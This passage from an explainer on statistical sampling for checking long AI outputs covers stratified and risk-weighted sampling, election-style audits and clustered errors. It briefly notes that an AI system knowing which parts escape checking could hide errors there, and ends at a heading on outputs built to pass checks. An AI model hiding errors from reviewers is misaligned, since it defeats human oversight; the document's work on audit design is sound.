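| 1,000 | 4 | 527 | 586 | 753 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 287 | 369 |

The checker doesn't know K, the number of errors, in advance, so they should set it to the smallest number that would change what they do with the output. For background reading that might be ten false claims in 200, and for a proof it is one bad step.

### When to give up random sampling

Random sampling stops being worthwhile when the required sample exceeds about half of the output. In the table, that happens when the output has four errors or fewer, whatever its length. So if fewer than five errors would be enough to matter, reading everything or changing the method is better than random sampling.

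It makes sense to read all 64 steps of the derivation, because a sample would need 61 of them to have a 95% chance of including the bad step if there is only one. But reading the whole 1,000-action record would take more than 33 hours at two minutes an action, and a checker with 70% sensitivity would still have a 30% chance of missing a single disastrous action.

The alternative is to check all the units at once, even with a less sensitive method. Brunner proposes doing this for salamanders by testing the water that a whole shipment shares for the fungus's DNA, rather than swabbing individual animals. Every infected animal sheds DNA into the water, so detection doesn't depend on which animals the inspector picks. In Brunner's calculations, this can work better than swabbing in large shipments even when a single water test is much less sensitive than a swab, though the method still needs testing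 in practice.

Software can play the same role for text. Suppose an automatic checker checks all 200 claims and flags 30% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It will catch a lone error 30% of the time and raise about ten false alarms, which a person can recheck faster than a sample of 20. To match that 30% by random sampling, a person with 70% sensitivity would have to read 86 claims. The comparison holds only if the software can detect the kind of error in question. A program that only recomputes totals, for example, won't detect a misquoted source.

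The checker can also read only the claims that the report's recommendation depends on. Suppose it depends on 15 of the report's 200 claims, and one of those 15 is wrong. A person who spots 70% of the errors they read has a 70% chance of catching it by reading all 15. If the same person read 20 claims drawn at random from the whole report, the chance would be 7%.

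## Choosing parts by risk

The 15 claims behind the recommendation are worth reading in full because an error in them would do the most damage. A checker can apply the same idea to the whole report by making risky claims more likely to be selected than safe ones. How much more likely depends on whether the checker wants to find errors or measure the error rate, because a plan that works well for one can work poorly for the other.

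Suppose the checker has time for 20 checks and has marked 20 of the report's 200 claims as risky, perhaps because they contain calculated figures. Suppose also that the marking is good enough for these 20 claims to include 60% of the errors. If the report has 10 false claims, 6 are among the 20 risky claims and 4 are among the other 180.

### Sampling each group separately

In *stratified sampling*, the checker divides the units into groups, called *strata*, and draws a separate random sample from each. *Proportional allocation* shares out the checks by group size:

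**n_h = n × N_h / N**

Here n is the total number of checks, N the number of units in the output, N_h the number of units in group h, and n_h the number of checks that group receives. In the example, the checker draws 2 risky claims and 18 others. Every claim still has a 10% chance of selection, but the sample can no longer miss all the risky claims by chance.

*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, also takes account of how much the verdicts vary within each group:

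**n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k**

The sum runs over all the groups, and S_h is the standard deviation of the verdicts in group h. For right-or-wrong verdicts, S_h equals √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the group's error rate. The risky claims have an error rate of 30%, so S is 0.458, and the others have an error rate of 2.2%, so S is 0.147. Multiplying each S by its group's size gives 9.2 and 26.5, so the checker should draw 5 risky claims and 15 others.

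To estimate the report's overall error rate, the checker multiplies the error rate found in each group by that group's share of the report and adds the results. With a sample of 20 claims, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) is 4.6 percentage points for simple random sampling, 4.3 for proportional allocation and 3.8 for Neyman allocation. A checker using simple random sampling would need about 29 claims to match the Neyman plan.

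Gains of this size also appear in practice. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated an AI model's score on a set of test questions from a small number of graded answers. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much those answers disagreed. Their approximate version of Neyman allocation needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy, depending on the test.

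The Neyman formula requires the error rates the checker is trying to find, so in practice the checker has to estimate them from earlier reports or a small pilot sample. It also assigns more checks to groups whose verdicts are hard to predict, which may not be the groups with the most errors. For example, a group that is 95% wrong gets the same share of checks as an equally large group that is 5% wrong.

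### Checking the risky parts first

A checker who mainly wants to find errors should spend all 20 checks on the 20 risky claims. If the report has a single error and there is a 60% chance that it is in the risky group, this plan finds it 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a uniform draw. If the checker recognizes an error only 70% of the time, the chances fall to 42% and 7%. But this plan leaves the other 180 claims unchecked. With 40 checks, the checker could read the whole risky group and a random 20 of the others.

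*Sampling with probability proportional to risk* is a compromise. The checker gives each unit a positive score r_i and sets its inclusion probability to:

**π_i = n × r_i / Σ r_k**

If the formula gives a unit a probability above 1, the checker always examines that unit and divides the remaining checks among the rest. In the example, each risky claim has a 3% chance of being the only error, and each other claim has a 0.22% chance. Using these chances as scores gives inclusion probabilities of 60% and 4.4%, so the sample contains about 12 risky claims and 8 others. This plan finds the error 38% of the time.

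The score can also reflect the consequences of an error. Suppose one action in an agent's record has a 1% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $10,000, while another has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $10. The expected losses are $100 and 50 cents, so the first action should be 200 times as likely to be sampled, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

A sample that favours risky units exaggerates the error rate unless the checker corrects for it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, divides each error found by the chance of finding it:

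**estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ 1/π_i, summed over the faulty units in the sample**

A faulty unit has probability π_i of entering the sample and counts as 1/π_i errors if selected, so on average it counts as one error. The estimate is therefore unbiased (right on average), provided that every unit has some chance of selection and the checker recognises every fault.

In the example, each false risky claim counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, errors, and each false claim from the other group counts as 22.5 errors. If the checker finds three false claims among the 12 risky ones and none among the other 8, the estimate is 5 errors in the report, or 2.5%, although 15% of the sample was false. One false claim among those 8 would raise the estimate to 13.75%. Because one false claim can change the estimate this much, the standard error is 4.7 points, slightly larger than for a simple random sample.

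### What wrong risk scores cost

All these figures assume that the 20 marked claims contain 60% of the errors. Those claims would contain only 10%, their share of the report, if the marks were useless, and even less, say 2%, if the marks were misleading. The table compares the plans, each with 20 checks and a checker who recognises every error. The standard errors assume ten false claims.

| Risky + other claims checked | Finds a lone error: good marks | Useless marks | Misleading marks | Standard error: good marks | Useless marks |
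|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 10% | 10% | 10% | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 + 15 (Neyman) | 18% | 10% | 9% | 3.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 12 + 8 (by risk) | 38% | 10% | 6% | 4.7 points | 6.8 points |
| 20 + 0 | 60% | 10% | 2% | no estimate | no estimate |

Useless marks don't make a sample less likely than a uniform draw to find a lone error, but misleading marks do. Even useless marks worsen the estimate of the error rate, though. With them, the 20 checks in the 12 + 8 plan give an estimate no better than one from about 10 simple random draws, because only 8 of the checks cover nine-tenths of the report.

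In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found the same problem with real survey data. They trained an AI model on so little data that its uncertainty estimates were poor, then used those estimates to decide whose answers to collect. The resulting survey estimates were less accurate than those from uniform sampling. Units with a very small inclusion probability and a large error cause this loss of accuracy, because each one gets a very large weight if drawn.

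### Where risk scores come from

The type of claim is the easiest basis for a score. Numbers are natural candidates for a high score, and there is evidence that AI systems often misreport them. *DataSTORM* (2026), which presents a system that writes reports from databases, describes a check of 50 randomly chosen numerical claims from 18 of the system's reports. Five did not match the table they cited, although none of the database queries was clearly wrong. This suggests that the mistakes arose when the system turned results into sentences. The check did not cover claims without numbers, so it can't show that numerical claims are riskier than others.

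Finding a number in the source files doesn't show that it supports the claim. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labeled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the value accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

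Claims about cited work also deserve a high score. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined 38 cases in which an AI system claimed that a supplied paper came close to answering a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of these claims, or 68%, though the uncertainty interval runs from 38% to 100%. Huang and colleagues' taxonomy of report errors suggests other warning signs, such as a cause inferred from a correlation or a finding stated without its original qualifications.

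A checker can also choose units by how much depends on them. In a report, this means favouring the claims behind the recommendation and any figure that several later calculations use. This works less well for the 64-step derivation. An error in a step that supports 40 later ones may be harder to repair, but an error near the end also invalidates the proof.

The first actions to check in a task record are those that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used an AI model to classify 998,481 actions by agents, and the model labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 1,000-action record would contain about eight irreversible actions. At two minutes each, a checker could read them all in about 16 minutes, while a uniform sample of eight actions would have less than a 1% chance of including any particular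 irreversible one. An agent whose job is to send emails would have many more. Privacy rules also prevented Anthropic from inspecting the actions by hand to confirm the classifications.

### How well AI reviewers predict errors

An AI reviewer can score every unit cheaply, but its flags are informative only if it flags faulty units more often than correct ones. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in correct records of a simulated customer-support agent and compared how often AI judges flagged the faulty records and the originals. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For each of four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty records, but it flagged the matching originals just as often, so these flags were worthless. Another judge, a smaller model, flagged 99% of the faulty records and all of the correct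 ones.

The best judge in the study read every step. It flagged 86% of the faulty records and none of 100 correct ones, but it usually missed false promises that the researchers had added to the final reply. A sample of 100 correct records is also too small to show how often a flag would be right when faults are rare. The judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, so if 5% of records were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its flags could be right. The study used small models and artificial faults, so its figures are weak evidence of how today's leading models would perform.

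More recent systems do separate correct claims from wrong ones. The systems in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* checked the 38 claims about papers and rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and 3 of the 12 correct ones. Someone who read only the 24 rejected claims would find most of the errors but miss the 5 wrong claims among the 14 that passed.

Software that traces numbers to their source also leaves some claims uncertified. Of the 85 numerical claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program certified, people could trace 92% to the right source. They could also trace most of the claims it did not certify, 57% in one sample and 72% in another. It is therefore reasonable to give uncertified claims a higher risk score, but the lack of a certificate is weak evidence that a claim is false.

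Confidence scores have the same limits. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a method for estimating the chance that an AI answer is correct. The group with the highest confidence scores contained 35% to 43% of the answers and only 9% of the errors, but 10% to 12% of the answers in that group were wrong. People who reviewed the least confident answers first would have to read 79% of them before the whole set was 95% accurate.

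A score that works for one model may fail for another. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* tested a score based on whether a model's other answers contradict a claim. The average gap between the score and the actual share of correct claims was 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for a Llama 4 model. A poorly calibrated score can still rank claims usefully, but the checker should not use it as a probability in the sampling formulas.

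Naming the exact faulty step is even harder for an AI system. In *FALAT* (2026), which traces failures in agents' task records, the best setup found the right step in 46% of automatically generated records and 29% of hand-crafted ones. A checker who read only the step it named would miss the fault in most records.

### Checking some low-risk parts at random

All of these scores miss some errors, so the checker should reserve some checks for a random sample of the low-risk units. Without that sample, the checker has no evidence about most of the output and cannot discover that the scores are wrong. A system that knew which units would escape checking could also hide errors in those units.

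One report may not provide enough random checks to test the scores. If 4 of the 180 low-risk claims are false, a random sample of 20 will include at least one of them only 38% of the time. But a checker who samples 20 low-risk claims from each of ten reports will have 200 results, and can compare their error rate with the rate among risky claims. If the two rates are close, the scores are not helping and the checker should return to uniform sampling.

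The results for the two groups should appear separately. Suppose the checker reads all 20 risky claims and finds 5 false, then reads a random 20 of the other 180 and finds 1 false. The raw total of 6 in 40, or 15%, is not the error rate of either group or of the whole report. Each risky claim has a weight of 1 and each randomly drawn claim has a weight of 9, so the estimate is 5 + 9 = 14 false claims in 200, or 7%. Readers also need the separate figures because the 5 is a complete count for its group, while the 9 is a guess based on one error.

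The distortion can be very large when errors are rare. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) built a small test set for AI systems that detect money laundering. They started with more than a million artificial transactions whose true labels they knew, then kept all 1,251 illicit ones and sampled 2,502 legitimate ones. A program that flagged everything would be right 33.3% of the time on this small set, but only 0.123% of the time on the full data. Weighting each transaction by 1/π_i recovers the 0.123% figure, and the researchers report weighted and unweighted results separately.

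### Audits that continue until the evidence is strong

The plans so far fix the number of checks in advance. In a *risk-limiting audit*, election officials instead decide when to stop based on what they find. They compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported results, and if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has a large, preset chance of leading to a full hand count. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes the first four such audits, which took place in three counties in 2008.

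A risk-limiting election audit measures how strongly a sample of ballots supports the reported winner. If the evidence is weak, officials draw more ballots, continuing to a full count if necessary. Earlier audits used samples large enough to give a good chance of finding at least one error. That was little help in practice, because machines and people will always read a few hand-marked ballots differently, and one discrepancy is weak evidence about who won. Some risk-limiting audits give each batch of ballots a chance of selection proportional to the largest error it could contain, a technique also used in financial auditing.

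Checking individual ballots against their electronic records takes a sample of only about 1,200 ballots when the winner leads by 1% and the accepted risk is 5%, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026). The method needs an accurate count of the ballots in each batch, and errors in that count about as large as the winner's lead can invalidate the audit. An incomplete list of claims would undermine an audit of an AI report in the same way.

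Election audits can use small samples because overturning a 1% lead in a large election takes thousands of miscounted votes. If one wrong claim can overturn a report's conclusion, the report is like an election decided by a single vote, and an audit would have to check nearly every claim.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to company accounts, where an AI system may have scored every transaction but nobody knows how good the scores are. The auditor estimates m, the fraction of the total value that is misstated. If transaction i makes up a share v_i of the total value, and a fraction f_i of that transaction's value is misstated, then m = Σ v_i f_i. The auditor examines one transaction at a time and stops when the range of plausible values for m is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide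 at 95% confidence.

When transaction i is drawn, the auditor records v_i f_i / q_i, where q_i is the probability that it would be drawn next. Dividing by q_i, called *importance weighting*, corrects for unequal chances of selection, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does. To find the plausible range, the method tests each possible value of m with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the method rules out any value whose gambler does. The 5% limit covers the whole audit, so the auditor can look at the results after every transaction without weakening it.

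The ideal draw would make q_i proportional to v_i f_i. Every recorded figure would then be the same, and one draw would reveal the answer. The auditor doesn't know f_i, so Shekhar and colleagues offer these substitutes:

- Without reliable scores, draw in proportion to value, v_i.
- If the AI score s_i is known to be within a fixed percentage of f_i, draw in proportion to v_i s_i.
- If the quality of the scores is unknown, draw in proportion to value and use the scores only to adjust the findings.

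The adjustment adds β × (score of the drawn transaction − average score expected from that draw) to each finding. The term in brackets averages zero whether the scores are good or bad, so it cannot bias the result. β is recalculated from the transactions already examined. If scores and misstatements have been correlated in those transactions, the adjustment cancels some of the random variation; otherwise β stays near zero and the scores have little effect.

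Shekhar and colleagues tested this on simulated accounts in which large transactions were, on average, 10 to 1,000 times the size of small ones. Drawing by value narrowed the range faster than drawing uniformly in all four settings, especially when there were few large transactions. Scores within 10% of the truth reduced the work further. To test scores of unknown quality, they used 200 transactions, 40 of them large, and varied how closely the scores tracked the misstatements. The adjustment greatly reduced the number of checks when the scores were good, and helped less as the scores got worse.

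An auditor of an AI report could weight claims by importance instead of monetary value. If all claims are equally important, this is the same as sampling uniformly, and any reduction in the number of checks must come from using the scores.

### Choosing which AI outputs people label

Researchers who evaluate AI systems use similar methods to decide which outputs people should label. In *active inference*, which Zrnic and Candès (2024) introduced in *Active Statistical Inference*, a model predicts the label of every item, and people label more of the items about which it is unsure. For an error rate, the estimate is:

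**(1/N) × Σ [a_i + (y_i − a_i) × t_i / π_i]**

Here a_i is the AI verdict on unit i (1 for wrong, 0 for right), y_i is the human verdict, and t_i is 1 if a person checked the unit and 0 otherwise. The formula starts from the AI verdicts and corrects them with the weighted human checks. The better the AI verdicts, the smaller the corrections and the more precise the estimate.

Li and colleagues mix the risk-based probabilities with uniform ones to protect this method against bad uncertainty scores. In the simplest version, π_i = (1 − ρ) × risk-based probability + ρ × n/N, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half and 20 of 200 claims are checked, every claim has at least a 5% chance of selection, so no error found can count as more than 20 errors in the estimate. Li and colleagues choose ρ from data, moving towards uniform sampling when the scores prove unreliable. They tested the approach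 on tasks such as estimating how many news headlines contain misinformation, with GPT-4o's stated confidence as the score. The mixture was essentially never worse than either uniform or purely uncertainty-based sampling, and sometimes much better than both. The results are sensitive to how much error in the scores the method allows for.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning from the data how to turn uncertainty scores into sampling probabilities. *Metric Match* (2026) applies active selection to testing AI judges, using labels from several models to choose which texts people should label.

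Coarse groups may be safer than a separate probability for each unit. When Liu and colleagues gave each question its own weight, the method did no better than uniform sampling on any of their four tests. The smaller model often had high confidence on questions where the larger model had low confidence, and the large weights on those questions dominated the estimate. Sorting the questions into five groups avoided this problem. Their tests used questions with definite answers, so the benefit may not extend to claims that are harder to judge. For a person checking one report by hand, two or three groups are also much easier to manage than 200 separate probabilities.

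## Errors that occur in clusters

Errors in a long output often come in groups, because one mistake can make many units wrong. Suppose the AI system that wrote the 200-claim report misread a table's figures as millions of dollars instead of thousands. Every claim that uses a figure from the table is then false, and most of those claims are probably on the same page or two. This clustering badly weakens some sampling plans but does not harm others.

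### How one mistake spreads

A wrong definition can do as much damage as a misread table. If a report defines "active customer" too broadly on page 2, all its later customer counts will be too high, but they will look reliable because they agree with each other. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a model that gave internally consistent but incorrect explanations, which could seem credible to non-experts.

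When errors in an agent's work share a cause, it is often a faulty early step. Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 task records of research agents for *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), divided each into stretches of work with a single aim, and had experts mark the harmful errors. In one record, an agent asked to identify a snooker match from a list of clues settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking them all. It then called that match a strong candidate, used a fact about the winner to satisfy a clue about the loser, and finished with the same wrong match. The experts marked four of the eight stretches as errors, all stemming from the first choice. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which tests coding agents on long series of changes to a program, reports that a single early mistake can likewise cause test failures across dozens of later milestones.

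Sometimes the shared cause is one component of the AI system. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced 84.7% of the errors in one research system's final reports to the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements its material didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

Errors also cluster by output, so some outputs have several and many have none. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three AI tools questions about documents on the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained unsupported statements, and the published percentages imply about 36 such statements in total. If those 36 had been spread randomly across the 40 answers, about 24 answers would have contained at least one. The study is small, and only one researcher labeled the answers.

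### Where errors fall in long outputs

Studies of long outputs don't agree on where errors gather, so a checker can't rely on looking in one place, such as the last few pages.

The clearest evidence for a decline towards the end comes from summaries. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four small models summarise documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (word fragments). They divided each summary into fifths and used software to score how well the source supported each fifth. When a Llama model wrote long summaries of Wikipedia articles, the first fifth scored between 0.73 and 0.77 and the last between 0.58 and 0.69. A Mistral model's scores did not decline consistently and were often lowest in the first fifth.

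Longer texts can also be less accurate because the model runs out of things it knows well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people. When they raised the requested length from 100 to 500 words, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5%. They then tested three explanations:

- To see whether errors spread, they put a false fact into the opening sentence. The share of correct claims in the rest of the biography hardly changed (91.2%, against 90.8% without the false fact).
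- To see whether long text is itself a problem, they had the model write a section on the person's career after other sections of varying length. Its accuracy stayed at about 92.5%.
- To see whether the model was running out of reliable facts, they compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Covering two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Errors in these biographies were also only slightly clustered. Verdicts on neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and verdicts on claims further apart were essentially uncorrelated. Biographies are a favourable case, though, because claims such as a person's birthplace and first job don't depend on each other.

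Errors spread when each step uses the last result. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason before answering were not affected. The difficulty of each step matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models wrote out a counter and raised it by one each turn, and the counter stayed reliable where this running total had failed.

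In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a range of models write stories from 2,000 prompts and used software to find contradictions. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length. For six of the seven kinds of contradiction they analysed by position, the contradicting passage came, on average, between 34% and 49% of the way through the story.

Research agents also differ in when their errors occur. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents on 100 tasks chosen to provoke errors. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that seemed to lead to others came in the first third of the work. Salesforce's agent made more than 40% of its errors in the last third. The links between errors are uncertain because software drew many of them wherever one false claim implied another, which doesn't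 prove that one caused the other.

The kind of work may predict errors better than its position in the output. Wang and colleagues' experts found errors in 2.9% of the stretches where agents searched for material, 60.5% of those where they chose between candidates and 51.8% of those where they wrote the final answer. Part of this gap arises because the experts did not count failed searches or tentative guesses as errors. Even so, it is a good reason to give an agent's decisions a high risk score. The evidence on position is too mixed to justify skipping any part of an output, and most of it comes from models that newer ones have surpassed.

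### When clustering affects a sample

If the checker draws individual claims at random from the whole report, the detection formula holds however the errors are arranged. It uses only the number of claims, the number of false ones and the number of checks. Drawing whole pages is different. The table compares the two plans for a report with 10 false claims, when the checker reads 20 claims and recognises every error:

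| Plan | All ten false claims on one page | One false claim on each of ten pages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 claims at random | 66% | 66% |
| 2 whole pages at random | 10% | 76% |

*(Chance of finding at least one false claim.)*

Two random pages have only a 10% chance of including the one bad page. If the errors are spread out, sampling pages works slightly better than sampling claims. If the report has only one false claim, the two plans work equally well, since each has a 10% chance of including it.

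Clustering also matters when someone judges a model from a few of its outputs, since each output, like a page, is a group of claims. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites the general statistical rule that whether to adjust for clustering depends on how the researcher drew the sample, and that correlation within groups is not enough by itself to justify adjusting.

A shared cause can still make a random sample of claims less likely to reveal errors if it also misleads the checker. The detection formula for an imperfect checker assumes that they notice or miss each error independently, but a checker who accepts a wrong definition will accept every claim that relies on it. Suppose ten of 200 claims are false because of one shared mistake, and the checker has a 70% chance of recognizing it. A checker who reads all 200 claims then has a 70% chance of finding the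 problem, whereas ten independent chances would make detection almost certain. If the checker reads a random sample of 20, the shared cause lowers the chance of detection from 52% to 46%.

### How much precision whole pages cost

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how much more alike units in the same group are than units in different groups. If ρ is 0, finding a false claim on a page doesn't change the chance that the other claims on that page are false. If ρ is 1, every page is either entirely true or entirely false. In general, if one claim on a page is false, the chance that another claim on that page is also false is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the overall error rate. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.3, that chance is 33.5%.

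The *design effect* is the factor by which a sampling plan's variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. When the checker draws groups of m units, it is:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

The formula, which *GYROval* credits to the survey statistician Kish, comes from adding up variances. The variance of the number of errors on a page of ten claims is the sum of ten terms for the individual claims and 90 terms for how each claim varies with each of the others. Each of the 90 is ρ times as large as one of the ten. At ρ = 0.3 the sum is 10 + 27 = 37, compared with 10 for unrelated claims, so the design effect is 3.7.

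A checker who reads 4 whole pages of the report therefore checks 40 claims but learns only as much about the error rate as they would from about 11 claims drawn at random (40/3.7). If the true error rate is 5%, the standard error is about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for 40 claims drawn at random.

The checker can estimate ρ from pages that someone has already checked in full. Let B be the variance between pages (m times the variance of the page error rates) and W the average variance of the verdicts within a page. Then:

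**ρ ≈ (B − W) / (B + (m − 1) × W)**

Suppose that of ten such pages, one has five false claims, two have one each and seven have none. Then ρ is about 0.29. Without the worst page it would be about zero, so estimating ρ takes far more than ten pages.

The right value of ρ also varies with the kind of text. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, only neighbouring claims were correlated. If the same were true of a ten-claim page, nine of its 45 pairs would have a correlation of 0.1 and the rest none, so the average would be 0.02 and the design effect about 1.2. A page that draws all its figures from one source could have a much higher ρ.

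### How many claims to check on each page

Whole pages are cheaper to check, because the checker has to read the surrounding text and open the sources only once. Suppose this takes a minutes per page, and checking each claim then takes b minutes. For a fixed amount of time, the most precise estimate of the error rate comes from checking about this many claims on each page:

**m = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]**

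If the context takes 12 minutes and each claim takes 3, the best number is about three claims per page at ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0.02 it is 14, which is more than a page holds, so the checker should read whole pages. The table shows what 210 minutes buys when the checker draws pages at random and then draws claims at random within each page:

| Claims per page | Pages | Claims checked | Equivalent random claims, ρ = 0.3 | Equivalent random claims, ρ = 0.02 | Chance of including a lone error |
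|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 7% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 29 | 15% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 14 | 42 | 25% |

At ρ = 0.3, reading whole pages estimates the error rate no better than checking one claim on each of 14 pages. But the whole-page sample is more than three times as likely to include a lone critical error.

The ranking of the three plans reverses when the errors are clustered on one page. If one page contains ten false claims and the rest of the report is sound, a checker using the three plans would find the bad page 70%, 50% and 25% of the time, respectively. A checker who doesn't know whether errors will be clustered can reasonably choose about three claims per page.

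### Following up an error

After finding an error, the checker should look for others with the same cause by tracing the error back to where it began and checking everything that depends on that point. This could include every claim that cites a misread source or every action that used a wrong result.

Checking the neighbouring claims is a useful start, but related errors can be far apart. In *Lost in Stories*, for six of the seven kinds of contradiction, the original fact and the passage that contradicted it were on average 23% to 31% of the story's length apart. A text search is a more promising way to connect such passages than reading straight through, which is not dependable. Two professional novelists who read 200 stories in full found only 17% of the contradictions that the researchers had planted.

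The most visible error may also come late in the chain. Most of the AI reviewers that examined the snooker record noticed that the agent had confused the winner with the loser, but they missed that it had already chosen the wrong match. Correcting only the confusion would have left the wrong match in place.

Statisticians call this kind of follow-up *adaptive cluster sampling*. Thompson introduced it in 1990 for rare, clustered populations, such as some species of waterfowl. *Model-based Inference for Rare and Clustered Populations from Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (2020) notes that the method needs some prior knowledge of the population's structure. In a report, the citations and definitions provide much of that knowledge.

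The extra checks distort the error rate, because the checker makes them only where there are errors. Suppose 10 of the report's 200 claims are false, eight because of one misread source and two for unrelated reasons. A random sample of 20 includes one of the eight. The checker follows it up and finds the other seven, so 8 of the 27 claims checked are false. The apparent error rate is 30%, but the true rate is 5%. Over all possible samples of 20 with this kind of follow-up, the apparent rate would average about 18%.

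The simplest correction is to calculate the error rate from the original 20 random draws and list the errors from the follow-up separately. Here the estimate is 1 in 20, or 5%. The estimate won't always match the true rate this closely, but it is right on average.

Thompson's more general method also uses the follow-up. *Better understanding of the multivariate hypergeometric distribution* (2021) explains that the method relies on *networks*, sets of units in which drawing any one leads the checker to all the others. Each drawn unit is given the average value of its network, which smooths the results when errors differ in size, as with amounts of money. When units are marked only right or wrong, every unit in a network of errors has the same value, so the method gives the same answer as counting only the original draws.

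The checker can get a somewhat more precise estimate by weighting each network by its chance of discovery, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does for single units. A sample of 20 has a 58% chance of including at least one of the eight linked errors, so when the checker finds them, they count as 8/0.58, or about 14, errors. The estimate is then 7%, with a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the original draws alone. This method works only if finding any one of the eight errors would have led the checker to the other seven.

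Follow-up doesn't raise the chance of finding a first error, and the amount of extra checking it requires is hard to predict. *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (2018) lists the lack of control over the final sample size as a drawback of Thompson's design. If a wrong definition affects 60 claims, checking them will take three times as long as checking the original sample of 20. The checker can stop early and send the report back with the cause identified. The error rate from the original draws is still valid after an early stop, but the network weighting is not, because the checker doesn't know how large the network is.

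### Pooling claims from many outputs

Someone estimating a model's general accuracy might check 20 claims in each of 20 reports. Treating the 400 verdicts as independent would make the estimate look more precise than it is, because claims in the same report share sources, definitions and a topic.

*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for test questions that come in groups, and it applies equally to claims that come in reports:

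**clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]**

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the total number of claims, s_ic is the verdict on claim i of report c (1 for false, 0 for true) and s̄ is the overall error rate. The sum runs over all pairs of different claims from the same report. If verdicts within reports are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the ordinary standard error is about right. If they are perfectly correlated, each report counts as one observation.

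You can do an equivalent calculation by hand. For each report, subtract the number of false claims expected at the average rate from the number found, and square the result. Then add up the squares, take the square root of the total, and divide by n.

Suppose 4 of the 20 reports have five false claims each in their samples and the other 16 have none. The overall error rate is 20 in 400, or 5%, an average of one false claim per report. The squared difference from that average is 16 for each bad report and 1 for each clean one, for a total of 80. The clustered standard error is (√80)/400, or 2.2 percentage points, while the ordinary formula gives 1.1. Using the clustered figure widens the 95% confidence interval from 2.9%–7.1% to 0.6%–9.4%.

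Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for this method, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it tests a Bayesian model in which each group's accuracy varies around the overall accuracy.

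Checking more claims in the same 20 reports would help little. The example implies a ρ of about 0.17 within reports, so spreading the same 400 checks over 100 reports, with four claims from each, would give a standard error of about 1.3 points. However, the checker would have to read the context of 100 reports instead of 20. Asking the model to write the same report five times is no substitute for new topics, because a misleading source may cause the same error each time.

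## Sampling when the output may be built to pass

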